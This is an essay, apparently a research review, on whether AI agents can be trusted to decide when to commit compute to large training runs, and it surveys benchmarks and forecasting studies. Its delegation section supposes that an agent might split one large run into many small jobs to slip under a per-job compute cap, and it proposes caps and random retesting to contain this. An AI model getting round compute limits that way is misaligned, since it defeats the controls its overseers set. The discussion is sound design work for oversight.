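
| | Human team | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good changes that pass | 9 | 18 |
| Bad changes that pass | 18 | 196 |
| Share of passing changes that are good | 33% | 8% |

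The agent finds twice as many good changes, but the developer must test eight times as many candidates on the next rung, where each test uses more compute. After two more tests with the same accuracy, 65% of the agent's remaining changes would be good. This result depends on the later tests catching mistakes that the earlier ones missed. If all the tests miss the same problem, such as weakness on long texts, more testing won't remove the changes that have it.

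An experiment by Anthropic supports both sides. Its agents designed all of their own experiments on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and poor transfer of this kind is what makes scaling decisions difficult.

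Faster progress alone can't settle the dispute. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Those tasks may need less taste than choosing a training recipe does. Running more experiments at once may also stop helping at some point, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to run work in parallel could matter much more if automation made research inputs grow very quickly.

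A fairer test would give agents and experienced researchers the same ideas, small-scale results and compute, then train the recipes each group chose at a much larger size. If the agents did as well with equal compute, taste would not be a special obstacle. If they chose equally good recipes but needed far more small experiments, they would be making up for weaker judgement with speed. If they fell behind only at the largest size, however many small experiments they ran, those who call taste the bottleneck would be right about the most expensive decisions.

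### Four degrees of delegation

A developer doesn't have to hand over everything at once. The amounts below are hypothetical and assume a $300 million full run.

| What the agent may do | Loss from an error | Cost of review | Largest acceptable gap in error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | Depends on the person | The person decides anyway | None |
| Decide on small rungs | $30,000 | $400 | 1.3 points |
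| Decide within a budget | $3 million | $10,000 | 0.3 points |
| Commit a full run | $150 million | $300,000 | 0.2 points |

While the agent only advises, the person should write down a choice before seeing the agent's. Otherwise the two will agree too often, and the developer won't be able to tell from the record which would have done better alone. The agent should state a probability each time so that the developer can measure its calibration.

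On small rungs, the agent can accept or reject changes without approval. Engineers should retest a random sample of its decisions, including rejections, on a larger rung.

An agent with a budget can choose larger experiments and divide compute among them. The budget limits how much compute a series of bad decisions can waste, provided the agent cannot raise it. It should cap total compute as well as compute per job, since the agent could otherwise split one large run into many small ones. At this stage the agent could also have permission to pause a full run. A mistaken eight-hour pause on 10,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour, wastes $160,000, or about 0.05 units, and engineers can resume the run in the morning. Permission to end a run permanently should come later.

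An agent's record on full runs alone cannot justify letting it commit to one, because there will never be enough of them. The developer would also have to rely on hundreds of checked decisions at smaller sizes, some just below full scale, and on evidence that the agent's accuracy does not fall as the models grow. Even then, a $300,000 review is worthwhile if it prevents one wrong commitment in 500.

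## Why most evaluations leave the scaling decision out

A developer with no record of an agent's past decisions must rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. The best-known benchmarks of AI research ability test whether an agent can write code, train small models and improve a score. Agents can do well on them without ever having to choose between running a small test and committing to a large training run.

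### What four benchmarks measure

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) has seven research engineering tasks. According to the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), each involves either improving a model's loss or making a program faster. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents replicate published research, and *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can invent better training methods.

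| Benchmark | Task | Budget for each attempt | Scoring | Must the agent choose between a cheap test and an expensive commitment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE-bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours, one A10 chip | Medals, based on human entrants' results | No |
| RE-Bench | 7 engineering tasks | Fixed time limit | Loss or speed, compared with human experts | No, but one task involves a forecast |
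| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | 12 hours, one A10 chip | Weighted share of 8,316 checklist items | No |
| MLS-Bench | 140 methods to improve | 20 actions, at most 3 of them tests | Results relative to human methods | Only in a side experiment |

An agent on MLE-bench may try a small model before a long training run, but it doesn't have to, and a bad run wastes only hours. Compute hardly affected the results of an agent based on GPT-4o, which won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no AI chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The best agent of 2024, based on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9%. Many of these tasks no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a revised set of 72 problems that replaces those tasks.

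On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can call a scoring function that measures its progress exactly. In the task closest to a scaling decision, the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, but it doesn't have to decide whether the larger run is worth the compute.

In PaperBench, the paper being replicated already specifies the experiments, so the agent carries them out but doesn't choose among them. Its final scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours. The best agent scored 21.0% in 2025. OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance on a newer replication test with six biological AI models, but the two scores are not comparable.

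On MLS-Bench, the best agent that Lyu and colleagues tested averaged 36.0 points, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. That agent was based on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Lyu and colleagues wanted improvements that would hold at larger scale, but full-size tests would have taken too much compute, so they chose smaller settings in which the known methods kept their published ranking. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that the designers, not the agent, judged whether the small tests were a good guide to results at larger scale.

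### Why designers leave the decision out

One large run takes far more compute than a whole benchmark. The 140 tasks in MLS-Bench take 704.7 hours on an H100 chip, or about $1,100 to $2,100 at the rental prices used earlier. SmolLM3's main run took about 390 times as many chip-hours, and the 6,144 chips that pretrained Beam could finish all 140 tasks in about seven minutes. Budgets for individual attempts are also small. *ResearchGym* (2026) allows one A100 chip, 12 hours and $10 of language model use. But an evaluation doesn't need a frontier run to test a scaling decision. A designer could use a 1-billion-parameter model for the large run and 10-million-parameter models for the small tests. This would miss faults that appear only in very large runs, but it would still require the agent to extrapolate.

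A designer also needs to know how the rejected option would have turned out. Developers rarely train the recipes they reject, and using only the runs that went ahead would skew the benchmark. In the earlier example, an agent could be right 87% of the time without any judgement by approving every change that passed the medium-sized test, and the benchmark would leave out the good changes that failed that test.

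Most of the relevant records are private, but *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* searched 47,929 models listed on Hugging Face and extracted public training records from 4,503 of them. A training record shows how a run went, but usually not which alternatives the developer considered or why it rejected them.

Even a developer with complete records would have few independent cases. PaperBench has only 20 papers, but it allows partial credit across an average of 416 items per paper, whereas a choice between two recipes gives one answer. Runs that branch from the same checkpoint are not independent, so *Tea Leaves* kept them on the same side of its split between training and test data.

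Small tasks give fast feedback, so an agent can keep retrying instead of judging in advance what will work. *FML-bench* (2026) allows 100 optimization steps per task. If each step were a blind guess with a 5% chance of a good result, an agent would find at least one good result 99.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition. A developer with only one full run can't retry this way.

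Few benchmarks reward an agent for leaving compute unused. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), attempts that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 among attempts by the same agent and model. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, since an agent may continue because its search is going well. But if only the final result counts, an agent has no reason to stop when further tests are no longer worth the compute. Some newer projects treat compute as scarce. *RSIGym* (2026) counts data, training and evaluation against one budget, and *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) predicts which candidates are worth running.

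Finally, the model may have read the answers during training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset. When they disguised the competition descriptions, GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed (8.4%, compared with 8.5%), so memory did not seem to explain its scores. That result may not carry over to scaling decisions, because an agent can choose between two recipes just by remembering which one won, whereas in a competition it still has to build the winning approach it remembers.

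### Does skill at small tasks predict good decisions?

The main defence of existing benchmarks is that an agent that does well at small research tasks will probably make good large decisions too. This argument has some merit. Chan and colleagues point out that MLE-bench covers preparing data, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform poorly. Better debugging might have prevented SmolLM3's restart. General improvements in reasoning should also help with both small tasks and large decisions.

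A model can be good at speeding up training but weaker at work that needs judgement. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes its findings. The model was markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgement. METR suspects that much AI research provides less frequent and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually do. It also thinks Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to the speed test, which would make that score a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

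The side experiment in MLS-Bench gives more direct evidence, though it covers only five pretraining tasks. Agents could divide a compute budget among models of four sizes before submitting a method. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average on the main benchmark, did worse when given this choice. GPT-5.4, which ranked third of five, was the only agent that improved. Five tasks are too few to establish a new ranking, but the result is the opposite of what the defence predicts.

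Even a cheaper version of the same benchmark can be a weak guide to scores on the full version. Starace and colleagues made a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, although both used the same papers.

To support the defence, researchers would need to give many agents both the standard benchmarks and a separate set of scaling decisions with known outcomes. Agents with higher benchmark scores should make better scaling decisions, even among agents of similar general ability. Otherwise the correlation might only show that newer models are better at everything. The relationship should also hold as the large run grows from ten to a thousand times the size of the small tests.

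Such a study would need more agents than most benchmarks compare. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

### What developers' system cards assess

Chan et al. and Starace et al. both proposed their benchmarks as measures for the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set out the safeguards each company will apply when its models reach certain abilities, including the ability to do AI research.

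OpenAI assessed this ability in GPT-6 Astra with five evaluations. The model had to find bugs in the company's past research experiments, write fast code for its chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve existing models with further training, and solve the revised Kaggle problems. It scored 78.05% on the 41 research bugs, below OpenAI's threshold for High capability.

The small-model task, called NanoGPT, gives the agent one H100 chip and a target quality to reach as quickly as possible. The score is

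(baseline training time − new training time) / baseline training time

with a minimum of 0. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it cuts training time by almost three quarters. The formula has no term for the compute that the agent uses while searching for its solution. OpenAI itself cautions that the task does not show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate" pretraining runs at the frontier.

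The further-training task comes closest to a scaling decision. An agent has five hours on one H100 to choose the data and method, run experiments and submit an improved model. It must divide scarce time between testing and training, but a failed attempt loses at most five hours on one GPU.

Anthropic relies less on such tasks. Its models have passed the highest human scores on many of its older automated tests, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, mainly because staff who used it in their daily work did not find it close to replacing them.

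A model that could replace senior researchers would have to make good scaling decisions, so the first condition covers this ability in principle. But neither company's card reports a separate test in which the model must decide whether to commit compute to a large run. Either company may have tests it has not described.

CoBench, a test published by Anthropic, could be adapted to cover scaling decisions. In CoBench, the model is given the company's code, logs and internal messages as they were at a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The same records could show what researchers knew before a scaling decision. Anthropic would still need to train some of the rejected recipes to find out whether the researchers had chosen well.

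### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test of whether an agent can make scaling decisions should meet these requirements:

- **Known outcomes:** The designer has large-scale results for every option, including those a developer would normally reject.
- **A real gap in scale:** The large run is much larger than the tests, and the small-scale winner sometimes loses.
- **One commitment:** The agent makes its choice before seeing any large-scale result and cannot try again.
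- **A price on evidence:** Every experiment reduces the score, so stopping early can be the best choice.
- **Unseen answers:** The results are unpublished or appeared after the model's training data ends.
- **Enough independent cases:** The test has hundreds of decisions, and closely related runs count as one case.
- **Fair comparisons:** Experienced researchers get the same evidence and compute, and the agent must also beat simple rules such as always picking the small-scale winner.

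## Tests that ask for the outcome of past experiments

In a retrospective task, the designer describes a past experiment to a model, withholds the recorded result and asks the model to predict it. Such a test needs little or no new training, so it can include thousands of cases.

The main danger is leakage, where the model gets the answer without having to predict it. The result may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find it with a search tool. The description of an experiment can also reveal the result, for example by including a detail that researchers learned only after the run finished. If the designer trains a model on past experiments, some of those experiments may be near-copies of the test cases. The usual protections are to use results newer than the model's training data, limit searches to documents that predate the results, remove results from the descriptions,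 and keep experiments related to the test cases out of the training set.

### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. The model reads a research goal and a description of each idea, then predicts which idea did better on most of the conference paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes an idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cut-off of their base model, GPT-4.1. Their search tool returned only papers from before that date.

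Leading models at the time were right on about half of the pairs. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 was right on 77%. Models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the winner both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The models without fine-tuning may therefore have been slightly better at predicting outcomes than their scores suggest.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned model relied on shortcuts. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, but it did not simply favour newer ideas, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to pick them.

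Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the model was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, would have raised the human score to just 27. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a team could conclude after studying its own small-scale results.

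The test with the strongest protection against leakage used 35 unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, that researchers had already implemented for another study. Accuracy was 63.6%. Even with 35 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 77%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and the score on published ideas.

A much smaller model can learn a similar task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the sets covered the same years, so the original model's training data might already have included some of the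 results. The researchers therefore added 705 pairs from other fields, using results from 2024 or later, and report that some of the skill carried over.

The main test also left out the closest pairs, because Mule and colleagues kept only those whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. If those scores were normally distributed, about 43% of all possible pairs would be closer than that. A developer choosing between two good recipes will often face a comparison this close.

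### Predicting how much an idea will help

A developer with many candidate ideas needs to know how much each is likely to help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 288 ideas on eight old Kaggle competitions and ran each idea once. They then gave five models the existing program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. They analysed the 269 ideas that ran successfully and had usable predictions from every model.

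They divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes on the same task. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Share of the best idea's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 64% |
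| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 36% |

The last column assumes that results are normally distributed. If so, the idea with the highest prediction gives, on average, √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. Under the same assumption, Opus 5.5 would pick the better of two randomly chosen ideas about 75% of the time. All five models underestimated large changes.

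These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to get a wide range of outcomes. A developer's candidates are all meant to be improvements, so their effects would usually be closer together and harder to rank. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for experiments on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for those on identifying dog breeds. The models could not have read these results beforehand, because the experiments were new, but they may have learned which techniques work from public discussions of the competitions.

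### The value of past records

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether records of earlier experiments improve predictions. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings covering pretraining, later training and running finished models, which took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, then predicted the benefit of changes it had not seen.

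Without records, its predictions in five of these settings had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual results. Records from the same setting raised this to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, records from the other four raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. For that test, the researchers removed the tested change and its near-duplicates from the records, because a result from one setting could reveal the answer in another.

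The model also had to pick 3 of 16 candidates. Records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best candidate by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. In a search of eight rounds with three picks each, the best improvement found was 16% larger with records from the same setting and 12% larger with records from other settings.

Records can mislead a method that only looks for similar cases. One proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer, which had usually helped in other settings. A simple nearest-neighbour method therefore predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the baseline already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Even without records, the language model predicted that the result would get worse by 0.035.

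Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one pretraining setting and found that records mattered more than the choice of model. The worst model with records ranked the changes slightly better than the best model without them. Giving Opus 5 more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning level raised it to 0.89. A developer's private list of failed changes could therefore help its agents more than a newer model would.

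### Forecasting the rest of a training run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* comes closer to the work of managing training runs. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 public runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, and 232 that Hugging Face community members posted. The forecaster gets a run's settings, a description, parts of its code and the first 20% of its curve, and must predict the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

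The skill score compares each forecast with simply repeating the last value seen. For each run, let ρ be the forecast's average error divided by the average error from repeating that value. The skill over n runs is

S = 1 − (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ)^(1/n)

A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Suppose that repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on each of two runs, and the forecasts have errors of 0.05 and 0.30. The ratios of forecast error to repeat-the-last-value error are 0.25 and 1.5, so the score S is one minus their geometric mean, 1 − √0.375, or about 0.39. The benchmark averages the ratios within each group of similar runs and then across groups, so that a large group doesn't dominate.

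The table compares the two strongest language models with LC-PFN, the best curve fitter. LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves, and it takes only the numbers as input.

| Type of run | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| RL (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
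| Community runs (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

On pretraining and fine-tuning combined, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The language models clearly did best on RL, where rewards are noisy and the early curve doesn't predict the outcome well. Descriptions and code raised Opus 5's RL score from 0.33 to 0.43, but lowered its score on loss curves from 0.71 to 0.65. Every method did much worse on the community runs, mainly because their owners had recorded far fewer measurements.

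As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, past runs helped the models more than extra effort did. Adding the complete curves of three related runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Letting the models work as agents, with code and sometimes a search tool, cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised skill by at most 0.11. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 918 past runs took little more than an hour on one chip. That model matched Opus 5 on loss curves, but on RL it did worse than a forecast that repeated the last value.

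Tea Leaves also shows how much leakage can inflate a score. One trained predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings), and 0.28 without them. The community runs had a subtler leak, because the researchers had worked out each run's learning-rate schedule from its complete log. Using only the first 20% of the log would have changed the schedule label for 118 of the 232 runs.

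Memory does not seem to explain the language models' results, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.74 on 129 later runs by new owners. But a conventional method built from decision trees and trained on past runs scored 0.76, so a developer that mainly wants to forecast loss may not need a language model.

### Spotting failures and choosing which runs to continue

No method reliably flagged runs that would fail. The researchers compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. When the period shown to the models ended 2% of the planned run's length before the failure, the best models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time. When it ended 10% before the failure, this fell to 61 to 67%.

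In a more realistic test, each monitor checked a run at up to four points and was allowed to raise false alarms on one in five healthy runs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures, and a decision-tree method caught 41%. A simple threshold caught 51%, but its score is partly circular because it used the same measurement researchers had used to label 38 of the failures. If 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, GPT-5.6 Sol would catch about 4 and raise 18 false alarms. Most of its alarms would be false, so an alarm is enough reason for engineers to inspect a run but not to end it.

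Forecasts were more useful for choosing among pretraining runs. In a pilot study, the researchers replayed ten recorded sweeps. They "trained" all n runs in a sweep for the first 20%, then continued only the m runs with the best forecasts. As a share of the budget for training every run fully, this uses

0.2 + 0.8 × m/n

Using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, a developer could continue just one run per sweep. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the sweep's best was within 1% of the sweep's range of losses. To do as well by continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark, the developer would have to keep a quarter of the runs in sweeps from the Marin project and half in those from DCLM. Using the forecasts took 33.5% less training budget on Marin and 42.6% less on DCLM. In a sweep of 12 runs, for example, continuing one run past the 20% mark takes 27% of the full budget, and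 continuing three takes 40%. On fine-tuning and RL sweeps, choosing runs by forecast worked no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

The researchers also trained 72 small models. In half of them, a code change froze the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) after the 20% mark, so the early curves could not show its effect. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Every pair tested the same change, so predicting that freezing the embeddings would hurt was enough to get all 36 right.

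### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Using new experiments removes the risk that the results were in a model's training data. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six current models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. The model or team set a pass mark for every experiment, estimated the chance of reaching it, and ranked each set of five by how worthwhile the experiments were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three models judged the results.

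The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the agents' own reading and literature searches had not measurably improved their forecasts.

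The agents' rankings were weaker still. An agent's first choice matched the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it matched only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written down first (confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write their most obvious experiments first and then rank them in much the same order.

Models made all the judgements of quality, and there was no human comparison. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of how they ranked it, so they had little reason to rank carefully. They might choose better if each experiment used part of a limited budget.

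### How useful would such forecasts be for a full run?

The answer depends heavily on accuracy. Return to the earlier example, in which a change has a 60% chance of working, gains 20 units if it does and loses 50 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster is right about a share a of both good and bad changes, and the developer adopts only those it approves. The average result is

0.6 × a × 20 − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 50 = 32a − 20

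The forecast is therefore worthless unless it is right more than 62.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues reported 77% accuracy on published ideas, which would make the forecast worth 4.6 units, and 63.6% on unpublished ones, which would make it worth only 0.35. For a $300 million run, those values are about $14 million and $1 million, far more than the forecast would cost. But they assume that the accuracy would hold at full scale. A developer would also usually have small-scale results, and a forecast that only repeated what those showed would add nothing.

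A high score on pairs may also fail to carry over to longer lists. In another Tea Leaves task, models had to match training curves to the settings that produced them. With two runs, the strongest models were right 82 to 86% of the time. With four options, no model was right more than 34% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. If a model with 84% accuracy on pairs compared the right option with each of three wrong ones, and its errors were independent, it would be right 59% of the time. The researchers suspect that models compare two candidates with each other instead of evaluating each one properly. A developer choosing among ten recipes should therefore test its forecaster on lists of ten.

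Published ideas, like published recipes, are a biased sample. If a model is trained on them, its training data includes many comparisons between a successful new method and an older one, but few of the plausible ideas that failed, which fill a developer's list of candidates. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test were a better sample, though a very small one.

The largest gap between these tests and large training runs is scale. The pretraining models in Wang and colleagues' study had only 100 to 190 million parameters, and their experiments used an average of 65 chip-hours each, while Beam's pretraining used about 4 million. Bansal and colleagues stopped runs after 15 minutes, and Kanke allowed 45 minutes on one chip. Tea Leaves does test forecasts of future results, but only for the same run at the same size.

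None of these tests requires a model to predict, from the results of several recipes at small scale, which will be best in a much larger run. One could write hundreds of such questions about data recipes using Magnusson and colleagues' models, but those models only go up to 1 billion parameters. Their results have also been public since 2025, so a current model may have been trained on the answers.

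## Tests in which the agent must pay for its experiments

In most of the forecasting tests above, the model was given its evidence. A few benchmarks from 2026 instead make an agent choose its experiments and run them within a budget, or at least report the resources it used. These tests use recorded results or small models in place of full training runs.

### Buying the data for a scaling law

In the original SLDBench, agents received the results of small training runs and had to find a formula that predicted larger ones. In October 2026, Meng and colleagues released SLDBench v2, in which agents must also buy those results.

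Each of the 30 tasks has a catalogue of past experiments. The agent can see each experiment's settings and the charge for seeing its results, which is usually the compute that the original run used. It selects a batch, sees the results, revises its formula and decides whether to select more. When it stops, a program scores its formula on larger runs that were not in the catalogue. In the median task, the largest charge in the catalogue is about 9,500 times the smallest.

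The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three hidden runs have losses of 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4. Their squared distances from the average of 2.6 add up to 0.08. Predictions of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5 have squared errors of 0.02 in total, so R² is 0.75. Predictions of 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 have squared errors of 0.48 in total, so R² is −5, even though they put the runs in the right order. R² measures how close the predicted losses are to the actual ones, so an agent with a poor score might still choose the right recipe.

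Eight agents attempted every task three times with all the data and three times with only what they bought:

| Agent | Median R², all data given | Median R², data bought | Median share of full cost spent | Bought-data runs with R² of 0 or less, or no score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 18% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 0.54 | 22% | 21% |
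| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.40 | 5% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.74 | 0.35 | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% | 36% |

The agents were almost equally good at fitting a formula but differed more in how well they chose the data for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score when it was given all the data and the second-worst when it had to choose its own within a budget.

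Buying the data did no measurable harm in itself, since agents that bought the whole catalogue, as happened in 67 runs, scored about the same as when they got the data for free. The losses came from experiments that agents didn't buy in the other runs. Agents preferred cheap experiments, and Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the catalogue for 3% of its total cost. In one task, it never bought a result for two combinations of batch size and learning rate that appeared in the hidden runs, and its R² was −83.

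Meng and colleagues also fitted one fixed formula to data chosen by simple rules. With a budget of 2% of the full cost, choosing the cheapest experiments in every group (such as every model design) gave a median R² of −1.46. Choosing at random gave −0.08, and choosing across each group's whole range of costs gave about 0. Cheap experiments are nearly all small, so they contain little information about how results change with scale.

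### Two cheap points and an untested exponent

A run by DeepSeek V4 Pro on task T22 shows how this goes wrong. The task is to predict how often image models mislabel parts of a picture, given the number of training samples D. The models fall into 22 groups, one for each combination of 11 designs and two training methods. The 173 experiments the agent can buy use at most 640 million samples, while the hidden runs use up to 3.07 billion.

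The agent bought all eight experiments in each of four cheap groups to learn the shape of the curve. In 14 other groups, it bought only two, nearly always the ones with 1.28 and 3.07 million samples. It then used the same exponent for every group:

error = E + A/D^0.05

With the exponent fixed, two results are just enough to calculate E and A. The formula then predicts that going from 3.07 million to 3.07 billion samples will lower the error 6.5 times as much as going from 1.28 million to 3.07 million did. An exponent of 0.3 would fit the same two points perfectly but predict a drop only 2.9 times as large. If the error fell by 0.03 between the two points, the first exponent would predict a further drop of 0.20, and the second a drop of 0.09. None of the agent's results in those 14 groups could show which exponent was right.

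Its R² was −10.8, so its squared error was almost 12 times that of predicting the average. The 14 groups accounted for 96% of the error. A few larger experiments in those groups would have tested the assumption.

The agent had spent 4.4% of the full cost, close to the median for Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first. Spending little is therefore not a mistake in itself, although the agents that spent less tended to fail more often.

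Luck also had a large effect. R² changed sign between attempts at the same task on 20 to 47% of tasks, depending on the agent. When only the best of three attempts at each task was counted, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median R² was 0.76 with the data it bought and 0.75 with all the data. But a developer could not tell which attempt was best until after the large run.

The test has other limits. Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which a standard formula did poorly, and 12 of the 30 tasks came from one project. An agent can buy only experiments that someone has already run, so it can't design a better one. Spending more does not lower an agent's score. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether they would have made the same mistakes.

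Li and colleagues' algorithm for choosing experiments needs a person to supply the formula. An obvious next step is to let an agent propose several formulas and have such an algorithm choose the experiments that would best distinguish between them. This would probably have helped on T22 if the agent had listed more than one exponent.

### Choosing the size of each test run

In the MLS-Bench side experiment from May 2026, Lyu and colleagues used live training runs. Normally, an agent can test its proposed method in three training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. For five pretraining tasks, the researchers gave the agent the compute of the first two runs as a budget for up to 20 tests. For each test, the agent chose the model size (51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters) and the number of training tokens.

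A 51-million-parameter test uses about 2% as much compute as a full-size one with the same number of tokens per parameter. Twenty such tests would use less than a quarter of the budget. An agent could try many ideas on small models and still check the best one at full size. It could also skip the small models and run the same two full-size tests as before.

Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. The other four agents did worse, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used much of its budget. Lyu and colleagues blame weak scientific judgement. That is plausible, but the sample is small and all five models are now well behind the best.

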